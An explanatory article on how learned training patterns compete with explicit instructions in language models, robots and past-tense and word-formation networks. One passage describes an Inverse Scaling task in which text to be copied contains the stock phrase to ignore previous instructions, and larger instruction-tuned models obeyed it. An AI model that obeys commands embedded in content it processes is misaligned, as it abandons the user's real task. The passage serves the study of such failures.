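# Learned patterns versus explicit instructions in machine-learning models

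## What it means for a learned pattern to override an instruction

A language model is a program that writes text by estimating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to make these estimates from a huge body of human writing. The instructions people give it usually agree with the estimates, but sometimes the two conflict. For example, a model asked for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow" may well write "fonder". This example comes from Memo Trap, one of eleven tasks that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected in *Inverse Scaling* because larger language models tended to do worse on them than smaller ones.

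The familiar ending, "fonder", reflects a *training regularity*, which is a pattern that recurs in the training data or that training repeatedly rewards, whether or not anyone stated it as a rule. The request for "heavy" is an *explicit instruction*, a statement in the model's input of what it should do. A learned pattern can also conflict with a *correction*, a signal that an output was wrong. The output "fonder" alone can't establish that the pattern overrode the instruction, because a model that misread the request or lacked the ability to carry it out would also write "fonder".

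### How training leaves patterns that nobody stated

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, they cut a large collection of text, mostly from the internet, into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. If a saying appears thousands of times with the same last word, the model ends up giving that word a probability close to 1 when it receives the rest of the saying.

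A model trained only to predict text learns to continue a prompt, which is different from answering it. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), researchers gave several base models, which have had only this training, a prompt requesting a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overstretched pre-med student. One model responded with another question about what Clara should do. Another produced marking instructions that promised partial credit for good ideas. Both are reasonable guesses about what would follow such a paragraph in ordinary text. Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes a block of code often got an empty response, probably because documents often end after that mark.

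The second stage is *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of data, here requests paired with suitable responses. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) describe the aim as getting the model to follow new instructions as well as the ones it trained on. But the pairs also contain other regularities. Presumably almost every multiple-choice question in such a set asks for the right option, so the habit "pick the right letter" fits the examples just as well as "do what the request asks". Earlier work that Farajidizaji and Raina cite found models choosing the correct option after an instruction to do otherwise.

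In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scoring system is a model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Because the grade applies to the whole answer, anything that high-scoring answers happen to share, such as a tone or a pet phrase, can become more common along with whatever the developers wanted to reward.

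Later training stages do not reliably weaken the patterns a model learned in pretraining. In one task from McKenzie and colleagues, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing error. Larger models corrected the error more often, and accuracy fell more steeply with size in Anthropic's RLHF models and in an OpenAI series fine-tuned on highly rated samples. The researchers found this surprising because the extra training was supposed to make models better at following instructions. However, the models date from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers did not use the dialogue format that the Anthropic models had been trained on, which may have affected the result.

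### An instruction shifts the odds

An instruction doesn't switch a learned pattern off. The pattern sits in the weights and the instruction sits in the prompt, and both feed into one calculation. The model computes a score z for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so the odds between two candidates depend only on the difference between their scores:

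p(fonder) / p(heavy) = exp(z_fonder − z_heavy)

Suppose that without any instruction the odds favour "fonder" over "heavy" by 1,000 to 1. That is the model's *prior*, how strongly it favours an output before the instruction or any examples in the prompt have an effect. Suppose the instruction then multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 200. (Both numbers are invented.) Despite this large effect, "fonder" is still favoured by 5 to 1. A model set to produce the most probable token will write "fonder" every time and look as though it ignored the request. If it samples from the two in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "heavy" about once in six tries. McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two endings directly, which can show that an instruction shifted the odds even when the most probable ending stayed the same.

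Robot experiments provide some of the best recent evidence that an overridden instruction is still present inside the model. In *DeRail* (2026), researchers told a robot control model, partway through moving a bowl, to turn on a stove instead. In some runs it finished with the bowl anyway; in others it drifted part of the way towards it. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that the difference between the instructions persisted throughout the part that handles language but became much weaker in the part that produces movements.

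*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) goes beyond observation and intervenes on the model. It tests the hypothesis that a prior attached to one object competes with an instruction signal attached to another. If so, moving the prior's pull to the instructed object should change the robot's behaviour, and so should amplifying the instruction signal where it already was. Both interventions worked, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the model represents the instructed target correctly, but too weakly to override the prior. However, they could not isolate the prior from the object it was attached to, so the first intervention moved more than the prior. A robot choosing among a few objects is also very different from a chatbot, so the same claim about chatbots needs its own evidence.

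An instruction can also override a learned pattern. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which describes another robot model, reports that earlier, weaker versions often carried on with a grasp after the instruction had changed. The paper suggests that the training recordings may have caused this, because a gripper that reaches an object in them typically goes on to pick it up. When the target changed, the later version moved towards the old object for a moment before turning to the new one. That brief movement might come from the old habit or just from lag.

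### Statistical learning and rule induction

"Learned pattern" covers two different things, a distinction that comes from research on infants. *Statistical learning* means picking up on which things tend to occur together. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, describe it as learning by mere exposure that needs no immediate reward or feedback. *Rule induction* means inferring an abstract relation from examples, such as "the third item repeats the first", that holds whatever the items are.

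Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) gave the classic demonstration of statistical learning in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*. They played infants two minutes of continuous synthetic speech made of invented three-syllable words, with no pauses between them. The only clue to where a word ended was the transitional probability, the frequency of a pair of syllables divided by the frequency of its first syllable. This was 1 within a word and about one in three across a boundary. Afterwards the infants listened longer to sequences that were not words of this language, so they had evidently registered the difference.

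Three years later Marcus and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete. They played 7-month-olds sequences with the pattern ABB ("ga ti ti") or ABA ("ga ti ga"), then tested them on new syllables, such as "wo fe fe". The infants could not rely on transitional probabilities, because they had never heard any pair of the test syllables. Yet 15 of 16 infants in the first experiment listened longer to sequences that broke the pattern. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have a second mechanism that handles variables, and that a common type of neural network could not do the same.

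*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of that experiment in 30 laboratories, with 650 infants in the final analysis, and found no sign of rule learning. The data favoured the absence of an effect by about 30 to 1. The study used new syllables, which leaves some room for doubt, but the paper cites a separate study of Dutch infants that used the original ones and also found no effect. Other researchers have got neural networks to reproduce the 1999 result without explicit rules. Visser and colleagues regard the dispute between rules and statistics as unresolved.

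The distinction is still useful for describing what a machine has learned, as long as nobody infers the mechanism from the behaviour alone. A model needs only a memorised sequence to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder". But models also pick the correct letter in a quiz, against instructions, on questions they have never seen, so that habit has to be more general than any stored string. How far a pattern spreads seems to depend partly on variety in the examples. Aslin and Saffran report that learners generalise narrowly from a few instances and broadly from many different ones. Learners sometimes extend a pattern too far, as when a child says "goed" for "went". Nobody stated the pattern to the learners in any of the infant experiments, so those experiments can show how a habit forms but not what happens when somebody asks for the opposite.

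### The conflict test

To test whether a learned pattern overrides an instruction, researchers use a *conflict test*, in which the two call for different outputs. They usually report the *instruction-following rate*, the share of trials in which the output follows the instruction. A low rate is hard to interpret without three controls.

The first check is whether the model does the ordinary task, such as completing a familiar saying. If it doesn't know the saying, it has no learned pattern to override, and it can appear to follow the instruction only for that reason. McKenzie and colleagues found that the smallest models did slightly better than most larger ones at breaking an alternating series of letters, and suspected that this might be because they were worse at picking up the alternation.

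Next, the model should be able to state the instruction, for instance by naming the word that the sentence must end with. This also catches cases where a model treats the request as a slip. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) offers models only false endings to Italian proverbs, plus a "none of the other answers" option. The researchers wrote into the prompt that the options contained no typing errors, because they had noticed that models often answered as if the user had made a mistake.

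The remaining control gives the model the same instruction where no learned pattern opposes it, for example by asking it to make up a sentence that ends with "heavy". The table shows hypothetical scores, in per cent, for three models.

| Model | Completes the saying as usual | States the instruction | Ends a new sentence with the given word | Ends the saying with the given word | Likely failure |
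|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 22 | 18 | 3 | Does not understand the instruction |
| B | 95 | 94 | 21 | 4 | Understands it, cannot carry it out |
| C | 97 | 95 | 93 | 11 | Understands it, can carry it out, follows the habit |

The models perform similarly on the conflict test, but there is good evidence of an override only in Model C, where the size of the override is the drop from 93 to 11. Two controls separate C from the others. The weaker one is whether the model can state the instruction, since a model might repeat the words of a request without those words much affecting anything else it does.

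Published tests rarely include all of this, but Farajidizaji and Raina's comes closer than most. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family the same questions twice, once with a normal instruction and once with a contrary one, which told the model to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. Counting only the items a model got right under the normal instruction, they measured how often it repeated the right answer under the contrary one. On a set of school reading questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, got 70% right normally and repeated the right answer in 96% of those cases when told to answer wrongly. The 27-billion-parameter model got 95% right normally and repeated the right answer in 4% of those cases.

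The control for ordinary competence is there, but the other two are missing. Their absence matters most for the scores in the middle. The 9-billion-parameter model repeated the right answer to the reading questions 25% of the time, which is also the rate expected from guessing at random among four options. On the doubling task, a model that writes a number that is neither the original answer nor twice it is not counted as failing. Researchers could easily ask the same models for the opposite of the word "positive", with no review attached, or for twice 14. The results also depend on how the instruction is worded. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied enormously across three phrasings of the instruction, some of which it obeyed and others it mostly ignored. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure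 shows when models fail but not why.

### When the trained behaviour should win

An override is sometimes the correct behavior. Developers train chatbots to be harmless as well as helpful, and that training has failed if a chatbot stops being harmless whenever a user asks. It has also failed if a system with access to medical records discloses them whenever a message tells it to.

McKenzie and colleagues tested a related case, in which a later instruction conflicts with an earlier one. The models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and disregard any commands inside them. One sentence was a command to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves, and the right response was to copy it out. Small models could not do the copying. Somewhat larger ones could, but still larger ones did worse because they began to obey the embedded commands. Some of the worst results came from model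 series fine-tuned to follow instructions. Whether such a result counts as good or bad obedience depends on whose instruction the model should have followed.

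## Overregularised past tenses in neural networks

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed". Fewer than 200 are exceptions, which change a vowel ("sing", "sang"), stay the same ("quit") or use a different word ("go", "went"). *Overregularisation* is the error of adding "-ed" to an exception, as in "goed". Children make this error, and since 1986 researchers have argued about whether neural networks make it for the same reasons.

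### What children do

In the usual account, a child says "went" at first, later says "goed" some of the time, and eventually goes back to "went". Psychologists call this *U-shaped learning* because accuracy falls and then recovers. The child seems to be applying a rule, because they already had the right word and replaced it with one that adults don't use.

The dip is shallower than this account suggests. Marcus, Pinker, Ullman and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the spontaneous speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%, and the rate stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. Errors never outnumbered correct forms. The data did support one part of the U, a long period of correct use before the first error. Errors began around the time children started reliably marking the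 past tense of regular verbs, instead of saying things like "Yesterday I walk". Children made fewer errors on the irregular forms their parents used most.

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, objected that a low overall rate can hide periods with many errors. A child who said "goed" half the time for two months would barely raise an average over three years and every irregular verb. Maratsos found substantial periods of overregularisation in three children, Abe, Adam and Sarah, who were recorded from about age two and a half to five. Abe's rate was much higher than the others'. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put the usual rate at 5 to 10%, also well above the 1992 median.

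Researchers also disagree about whether the U describes a stage of development at all. The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman argued that children switch back and forth between the right and wrong forms of many verbs, at different times for different verbs. They called this a *micro* U-shape, and contrasted it with a *macro* U-shape, in which children get worse at all the irregular verbs together. A network may reproduce one of these curves but not the other.

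### Rumelhart and McClelland's network

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a network that had to produce the sounds of a verb's past tense from the sounds of its stem. The network had no explicit rule for the past tense and no separate list of exceptions.

The first problem was that words vary in length, while the network had a fixed number of inputs. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds, known as Wickelphones. If # marks the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#. They broke these down into triples of phonetic features, such as "a vowel, then an unvoiced sound, then an interrupted one". The network had 460 feature triples on the input side and 460 on the output side, with a weight for every pairing, or 211,600 weights in total, according to the University of Edinburgh's lecture notes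 *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012).

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, restate the calculation in modern terms. For each output feature j, the network adds up its inputs:

s_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i

Here x_i is 1 if the stem has feature i and −1 if it doesn't, w_ji is the weight between the two features, and b_j is a constant that training also adjusts. The network includes feature j in the past tense if s_j is above zero. The training procedure then compares this with the correct past tense, and wherever the network got a feature wrong, it changes the weights:

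w_ji ← w_ji + η y_j x_i

The correct value of the feature, y_j, is again 1 or −1, and η is a small fixed step.

Weight updates are the only correction the network gets, and because all the verbs share the same weights, an update for one verb can interfere with another. Each time the network wrongly leaves "-ed" off a regular verb, the update strengthens connections between that verb's features and the features of the ending. After enough of these updates, a stem like "go" may activate the ending too, even if the network previously produced "went". Further training on "go" and "went" moves the weights back toward producing "went".

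The network's output was a set of features, and computing which word fitted them best was too hard. Rumelhart and McClelland instead listed plausible candidates for each stem they tested, which for "break" might include "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked". They took the candidate whose features were closest to the output. Choosing from a list in this way makes it difficult to say exactly how accurate the network was.

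Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network on 420 verbs over 84,000 steps, according to the Edinburgh notes. (Kirov and Cotterell give 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular, which may include some used only for testing.) The order of training mattered most. Kirov and Cotterell describe a first phase with irregular verbs and a second with many regular ones. The network handled the irregular verbs correctly at first, got worse when the regular ones were introduced, and then recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland presented this as the curve seen in children.

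### Pinker and Prince's objections

In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued, among other things, that the training schedule had produced the U-shaped curve. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the schedule by saying that young children know disproportionately many irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince cited a survey showing that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant while they learn, and other work that found no early surplus of irregular verbs in children's own vocabulary. If these findings are right, the network's accuracy fell because of a change in its training data that children never experience.

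The 1992 study of children's speech supports this charge. Overregularisation did not rise with the number or share of regular verbs in parents' speech, children's speech, or children's vocabularies. Pinker was one of the researchers and had taken a side in the dispute, but the result is directly relevant to the schedule.

Pinker and Prince also criticised the coding of the input. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. Both words consist of the same Wickelphones, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no Wickelphones in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. The network could also easily learn to reverse words, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does to mark a tense.

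Pinker and Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of verb stems. It produced blends such as "ated", which children rarely say, and irregular forms of regular verbs, such as "pang" for "pinged". Ma and Gao (2022) recall in *How do we get there?* that it also produced "membled" instead of "mailed".

Pinker and Prince proposed instead that people store irregular forms in memory and use a rule for everything else. Marcus's *Why do children say "breaked"?* (1996) explains how this leads children to say "goed". A stored form blocks the rule, but the rule applies if the speaker fails to retrieve that form. Even an adult may say "strived", because "strove" is rare and hard to recall. Children have heard each irregular form fewer times, so their retrieval fails more often.

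The two accounts disagree mainly over what causes "goed". In the 1986 network, the regular and irregular patterns compete inside a single set of weights, and "goed" appears when the regular one is stronger. In the memory account, the rule applies only by default, when memory doesn't supply "went". One finding from the 1992 study favours the memory account. Irregular verbs were overregularised less often if they sounded like other irregular verbs, but not more often if they sounded like regular ones. If both patterns worked by similarity, one would expect similarity to regular verbs to have some effect too.

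Later papers often credit Pinker and Prince with the claim that no neural network could learn the past tense. In a letter replying to a critic, Pinker and Prince denied claiming that this was impossible in principle and said their concern was how people do it. On that reading, a more accurate network would not settle the question. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the debate.

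### Later networks

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder network, a type developed for machine translation. One part reads a verb sound by sound and another writes out its past tense the same way, so the network needs neither Wickelphones nor a list of candidates. They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and set aside a fifth of the total for development and testing. The training verbs stayed the same throughout.

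After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network got nearly all of them right, including 97.6% of the irregular ones. On verbs it had never seen, it got 98.9% of the regular ones right and 28.6% of the irregular ones. Its errors on the unseen irregular verbs were all overregularisations, such as "throwed". These errors don't show a pattern overriding anything, because the network had never seen "threw". An adult who had never come across "threw" would probably say "throwed" too. Kirov and Cotterell call the error expected and desirable.

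Better evidence comes from verbs that the network was still learning. Kirov and Cotterell saw no clear macro U-shape, but some individual verbs switched back and forth. The network produced "misleaded" at pass 8 and "misled" at pass 19. It went back to "misleaded" at pass 24, recovered, slipped again at pass 30, and was right from pass 41 onwards. For "fly", it still returned to "flied" at pass 62. The mix of verbs never changed, so a network can lose a correct form and regain it without the two-phase schedule of 1986. The effect did not appear in all the irregular verbs.

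Kirov and Cotterell also made the stronger claim that the network behaved like people when given invented verbs. Their human data came from an experiment in which Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes asked adults for the past tense of made-up verbs such as "rife", which might become "rifed" or "rofe". They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the network and the people put the forms in the same order of preference and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 on regular forms and 0.45 on irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for Albright and Hayes's older rule-based program.

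That result came from a single trained network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies that differed in their random starting weights and in which of two similar verb lists they used. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with the human answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 on regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 on irregular ones, so the published scores were probably not typical.

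Each network may be better treated as one person in the experiment, which would make variation between networks natural. Corkery and colleagues tested this by pooling 50 networks' answers to invented verbs. The pooled answers correlated with people's at 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones, and the old rule-based program matched people better on six of eight measures. Networks matched people better after only 10 passes through the training data, with correlations of 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. At that point they got just 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right, and the training that corrected this made their answers to invented verbs less like people's.

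Three later studies tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Beser (2021), in *Falling Through the Gaps*, compared a transformer with the encoder-decoder on 500 unseen verbs. Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, trained ten copies each of a transformer and four older designs. Ma and Gao trained transformers on verb lists with different proportions of irregular verbs. The table gives the percentage of unseen verbs that the networks got right.

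| Study | Network | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirov and Cotterell | Encoder-decoder, one copy | 98.9 | 28.6 |
| Wiemerslage and colleagues | Same type, average of ten | 97.5 | 9.1 |
| Wiemerslage and colleagues | Transformer, average of ten | 99.2 | 11.0 |
| Beser | Transformer | 94.0 (all verbs) | 7.4 |
| Ma and Gao | Transformers, range over 32 set-ups | 93.0–99.7 | 0–22.0 |

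The irregular scores are based on very few verbs. Beser's encoder-decoder got 18.5% of the irregular verbs right and the transformer got 7.4%, apparently five and two verbs out of 27. Even so, all of these networks clearly treat a new verb as regular unless something about it strongly suggests otherwise.

Of the models in Wiemerslage and colleagues' study, the transformer behaved most like people. Its correlation with human ratings of invented English verbs was 0.58 for both regular and irregular forms, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 for the rule-based program. On German plurals, where no single ending has a majority, its preferences still differed from those of German speakers. Across all the tests, a network's accuracy was not clearly related to how closely it resembled people. Ma and Gao found correlations with human answers ranging from above 0.7 to below zero, depending on the set-up.

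### The opposite error

The error "goed" extends the majority pattern to an exception, while "pang", for "pinged", extends a minority pattern ("sing", "sang") to a regular verb. A learner that makes both kinds of error equally often is unsure which verbs follow which pattern. Only a higher rate of errors like "goed" suggests that the learner favours the majority pattern.

Children wrongly apply irregular patterns far less often than they overregularise. Kodner and colleagues put the rate of errors like "pang" in English at about 0.2%, at least ten times lower than any estimate for overregularisation. They argue that neural networks still fail to reproduce this difference after four decades of improvements. Corkery and colleagues' networks, for example, preferred an irregular form for four of the invented verbs, while the people in the experiment did so for only one.

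Ma and Gao counted both kinds of error on real verbs that were not in their transformers' training data. The networks gave an irregular verb a regular ending 2,755 times, as in "seeked", and a regular verb an irregular form 144 times, as in "foun" for "fined". Each of the 32 set-ups ran five times on 20 irregular and 60 regular verbs, so these errors occurred in about 86% of the irregular cases and 1.5% of the regular ones. Children also make the first error more often than the second. However, the 86% can't be compared with the 2.5% found in children, who had mostly heard the verbs they got wrong. The 1.5% is several times the children's rate, but the networks' task was again harder because every verb was new.

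The strength of the regular pattern depends on how many different verbs follow it. With the full list, in which about 4% of verbs were irregular, Ma and Gao's basic transformer got 97% of unseen regular verbs and 2% of unseen irregular ones right. When they gave it equal numbers of each in every pass, its accuracy fell to 73% on regular verbs and rose to 23% on irregular ones. With 48 regular verbs and 129 irregular ones, the scores were 59% and 32%.

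### Competition on a known curve

Verbs are awkward material for studying this competition, because they differ in frequency, in sound and in the number of similar words. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, replaced them with numbers. ("Quasiregular" describes a system with a dominant pattern and systematic exceptions.) The network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has to learn this function:

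f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.8 if x is between 0.55 and 0.70

f(x) = sin(2πx) for every other x

The sine curve plays the part of "-ed", and the raised stretch plays the part of the irregular verbs. About 15% of the 256 training points fall in the raised stretch, and the mix stays the same throughout training. Because both solutions are known exactly, Sabatelli can measure where the network lies between them:

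Δ_t = average of (network's output after t passes − sin(2πx)), for x between 0.58 and 0.67

A value of 0 means the network is applying the regular curve to the exceptions, and 0.8 means it has the exceptions right. This measure is more informative than an error rate, which would rise with any kind of mistake.

Averaged over 20 runs, Δ reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 and then climbed towards 0.8. During the fall, the error on the exceptions grew several times over while the error on the regular points kept shrinking. Δ fell further when exceptions were rarer, dropping by about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the training points but hardly at all when they made up 40%. Sabatelli then changed the regular curve and kept the exceptions in the same place. Two of the three new curves also produced a dip, in one case from 0.768 to 0.412. The third produced almost none (0.005), and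 Sabatelli leaves open why.

The formulas suggest a possible answer. The sine curve averages about −0.70 over the stretch where Sabatelli measures Δ, so the correct values for the exceptions average about 0.10. A network that had learned nothing and gave 0 for every input would already have a Δ of about 0.70, and untrained networks often do start with outputs near zero. The same calculation gives starting values of about 0.89 and 0.69 for the two other curves that produced a dip, and −0.48 for the curve that didn't. With that last curve, the network would start on the far side of the regular solution and have to pass it on the way to the exceptions.

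So the early success with the exceptions may be due largely to the network's starting point. Lowering the exceptional stretch by 0.8 instead of raising it would help test this. If the dip disappeared, the first half of the U would not be evidence that the network had learned the exceptions and then lost them. The evidence for the second half is stronger. While the network learned the regular curve, its answers to the exceptions moved away from the correct values, even though those values were in the training data throughout, and more training on the same data brought them back.

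### Correction without instructions

None of these networks receives instructions in words. The input is a verb, sometimes with a tag for the required form, or in Sabatelli's case a number. If a network produces "goed", researchers can't explain that "go" is an exception. They can only train it on "go" and "went" again, so the same example both teaches the exception and corrects the error. Researchers therefore can't measure how often the network follows instructions. The closest equivalent to a control for competence is an earlier correct answer, such as "misled" before a return to "misleaded".

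Ma and Gao came closest to adding an instruction. They trained some of their transformers to write a label, "regular" or "irregular", before the past tense. In some tests they replaced the network's label with the correct one, which raised accuracy on unseen irregular verbs from 10% to 54% in one set-up and from 0% to 29% in another. Many of the failures therefore came from treating the verb as regular, although even with the right label the networks often chose the wrong irregular form. The label is still very different from an instruction in ordinary language, since it worked only because the networks had seen it with every verb in training.

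## Choosing between -ity and -ness: rules or analogy

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity ("available" becomes "availability") or -ness ("selfish" becomes "selfishness"). People and language models can both do this with adjectives that are new to them, and there are two main accounts of how. In *rule-based generalisation*, a learner decides a new case by an abstract condition, such as "adjectives in -ish take -ness", regardless of which known words the new one resembles. In *exemplar-based* (or analogical) *generalisation*, a learner compares the new case with stored examples and follows the most similar ones.

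An instruction that conflicts with a learned rule should be equally hard to follow for every word that meets the rule's condition. If the learner chooses by analogy instead, the difficulty should depend on how many similar words it has stored and how often it met them, so the same instruction might work for one word and fail for another.

### Why regular words cannot settle the question

Given the invented adjective "friquish", a learner with the rule "-ish takes -ness" will produce "friquishness". A learner that compares "friquish" with "selfish", "foolish" and "childish" will too, because all of these take -ness. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pile, a large public collection of text, contains 1,502 different nouns that add -ness to an -ish adjective and none that add -ity.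 The second learner will therefore produce "friquishness" whichever -ish neighbours it relies on.

A model can get every regular word right without having a rule, as Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out in 1986 about their past-tense network. Later research on language models mostly tested very regular parts of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, where rules and analogy predict the same output. In a study first released as a preprint in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues chose noun endings because the ending is much harder to predict for some adjectives. For example, "sensitive" gives "sensitivity", but "aggressive" usually gives "aggressiveness".

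They compared four classes of adjective. The table shows how many different nouns of each kind the Pile contains.

| Adjective ending | Invented example | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 11,081 | 1,034 |
| -ish | friquish | 0 | 1,502 |
| -ive | cormasive | 4,508 | 2,438 |
| -ous | momogorous | 1,372 | 2,450 |

These are counts of word *types*, in which each different noun counts once, however common it is. A count of word *tokens* includes every occurrence, so a noun that appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times.

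### Two simpler models for comparison

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, because it was trained on the Pile. They trained two much simpler models, one rule-based and one exemplar-based, on adjectives and nouns from the same text. They then checked which one matched GPT-J more often on new words.

The rule-based model was Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner, which was also used as a comparison for past-tense networks. It compares pairs of known words and turns whatever they share into a rule. From "sensitive" and "relative", it could form the rule "add -ity after -tive". It then merges narrow rules into broader ones and scores each rule by how often it gives the right result for the known words it covers. For a new word, the program applies the highest-scoring rule that fits.

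The exemplar-based model, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores all the examples and adds up their similarity to the new word:

total(-ness) = Σ_i n_i × similarity(new adjective, adjective i)

The sum covers every stored adjective i with a noun in -ness, where n_i is 1 if the model counts types, or the number of times the noun occurs if it counts tokens. The model calculates the corresponding sum for -ity and chooses the ending with the larger sum. Hofmann and colleagues also trained the rule-based model with type counts and with token counts, which gave them four models to compare.

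They generated 50 invented adjectives for each class and made sure that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two nouns, using 12 prompts. Some prompts were instructions, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and another was just the adjective followed by an arrow. *MORFES* (2026), a test of word forms in Modern Greek, explains that language models often respond to an invented word with a form of some frequent real word. Limiting the choice to two nouns avoided this problem.

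The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the accounts differ. The rule-based model's best rule for it was to add -ity after -tive, so it predicted "pepulativity" whether it counted types (each noun once) or tokens (every occurrence). The exemplar-based model relied on similar adjectives. Of the nouns formed from adjectives in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, and when the model counted types, it also predicted "pepulativity". But many of the most similar adjectives have a common noun in -ness. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity". When the model counted tokens, it predicted "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

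The next table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-J, in per cent, averaged over the prompts.

| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, the regular classes don't distinguish between rules and analogy. All four models always predicted -ity for -able and -ness for -ish, so their scores in those rows only measure how often GPT-J did the same. For the two variable classes, the exemplar-based model that counted tokens matched GPT-J most often. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not form these nouns by rule and probably forms them by analogy.

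That conclusion seems stronger than the numbers justify. For -ive adjectives, the best exemplar-based model agreed with GPT-J 2.6 percentage points more often than the best rule-based one, and the difference was not statistically significant. For -ous adjectives, the difference was 4.6 points and significant. When both models counted types rather than tokens, the rule-based one agreed with GPT-J more often in both classes. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results are good evidence that token frequency affects GPT-J's choices, but weaker evidence against rules in general, because another rule-based model might have matched GPT-J better.

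### Does a model store regular words?

A model might also use rules for regular words and analogy for the rest, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for the past tense. A speaker who knows how to form "selfishness" would then not need to store it, so how often they have heard it should not matter.

To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took nouns that occur in the Pile with only one of the two endings. They measured GPT-J's confidence in the form it had seen:

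confidence = log p(noun in the Pile) − log p(noun with the other ending)

They compared nouns that occurred no more than ten times with nouns that occurred over 100 times, all formed from ten classes of adjective. GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns in every class and with every prompt, even for adjectives ending in -ish and -less, which almost always take -ness. The effect was larger in classes where -ity and -ness were more evenly matched, and this balance accounted for about 75% of the variation in its size. Exemplar-based models predict this pattern, because when similar words support both endings, the choice depends more on how well the learner knows the word itself.

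The result is strong evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns, but it doesn't show that GPT-J uses them to choose endings for new adjectives. Even a model with a perfect rule for new adjectives would give extra probability to "selfishness" after seeing it thousands of times in training. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorise examples but generalise only by rule. Their evidence against this comes from the invented adjectives, where the margins were small.

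GPT-J rarely made mistakes, but with one of the 12 prompts it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity" to the forms in -ness. A rule that depended only on the ending -ish could not produce these mistakes. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that GPT-J was also responding to the earlier part of the word, which doesn't affect the choice in English.

### People seem to count types

Earlier research suggested that people generalise over types. If so, "manipulativeness" should count once for a speaker, however often they have heard it. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the -ity and -ness nouns for the invented adjectives, with 11 people judging each word. The exemplar-based model that counted types agreed with the majority on 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous ones. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a larger and more recent model, agreed on only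 44% and 40%, and its choices were closer to those of the simple models that counted tokens.

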